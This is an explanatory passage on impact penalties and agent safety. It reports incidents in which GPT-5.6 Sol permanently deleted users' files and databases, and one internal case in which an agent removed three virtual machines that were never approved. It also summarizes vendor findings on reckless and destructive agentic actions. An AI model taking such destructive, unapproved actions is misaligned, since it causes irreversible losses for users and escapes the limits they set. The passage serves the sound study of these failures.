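In its accounts of this training, OpenAI describes rewarding particular good behaviour in simulated sessions and mentions no general impact penalty. These rewards are closer to the penalties that other researchers learn from feedback. This approach needs no auxiliary goals and fits Turner's view that reward builds habits. But somebody has to think of each kind of damage and simulate it, as the jump between the two tests suggests.

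OpenAI also trained GPT-5.4 to ask the user before certain risky actions, following a policy in its instructions. The model scored 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.94 for confirmations in general. Lindner and colleagues suggested that an agent should ask when its impact penalty is high. A written policy is easier to check and change, but it covers only the actions its writers thought of.

Newer models have not improved steadily. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 had a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in simulated workplaces, including ones that lose data, according to OpenAI's safety overview for the model. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions were substantially rarer in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7,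 but that the later Mythos 5 still sometimes takes them to serve a user's goals. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, explains that "reckless" means ignoring safety limits that are common sense or that someone has stated. Each company uses its own tests, so their results can't be compared.

### Reported incidents

In July 2026, users complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes a screenshot from one of them, Matt Shumer, in which the agent runs a command that permanently deletes files instead of moving them to the trash. Shumer acknowledged using a mode that gives the agent full access to the computer.

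The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says that users also lost entire operational databases. It classifies the case as an incident, meaning that harm occurred. An AI system wrote the explanation for this classification from press coverage, so the entry does not independently confirm users' reports.

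OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. According to eWeek, OpenAI warned in the model's system card that the model could be too persistent and treat anything not explicitly prohibited as allowed. OpenAI recommended that users supervise longer coding jobs. In one internal case, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on a real one. The agent could not find them and removed three others without asking.

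An AUP penalty might not have prevented this mistake. Removing a virtual machine is a large and perhaps irreversible change whether or not the user has approved it, so the penalty would be about the same for the right three machines as for the wrong three. A λ high enough to stop the agent from removing the wrong machines could also have stopped it from removing the right ones. The two cases differ only in the user's permission, which an auxiliary reward would reflect only if its designer had included it.
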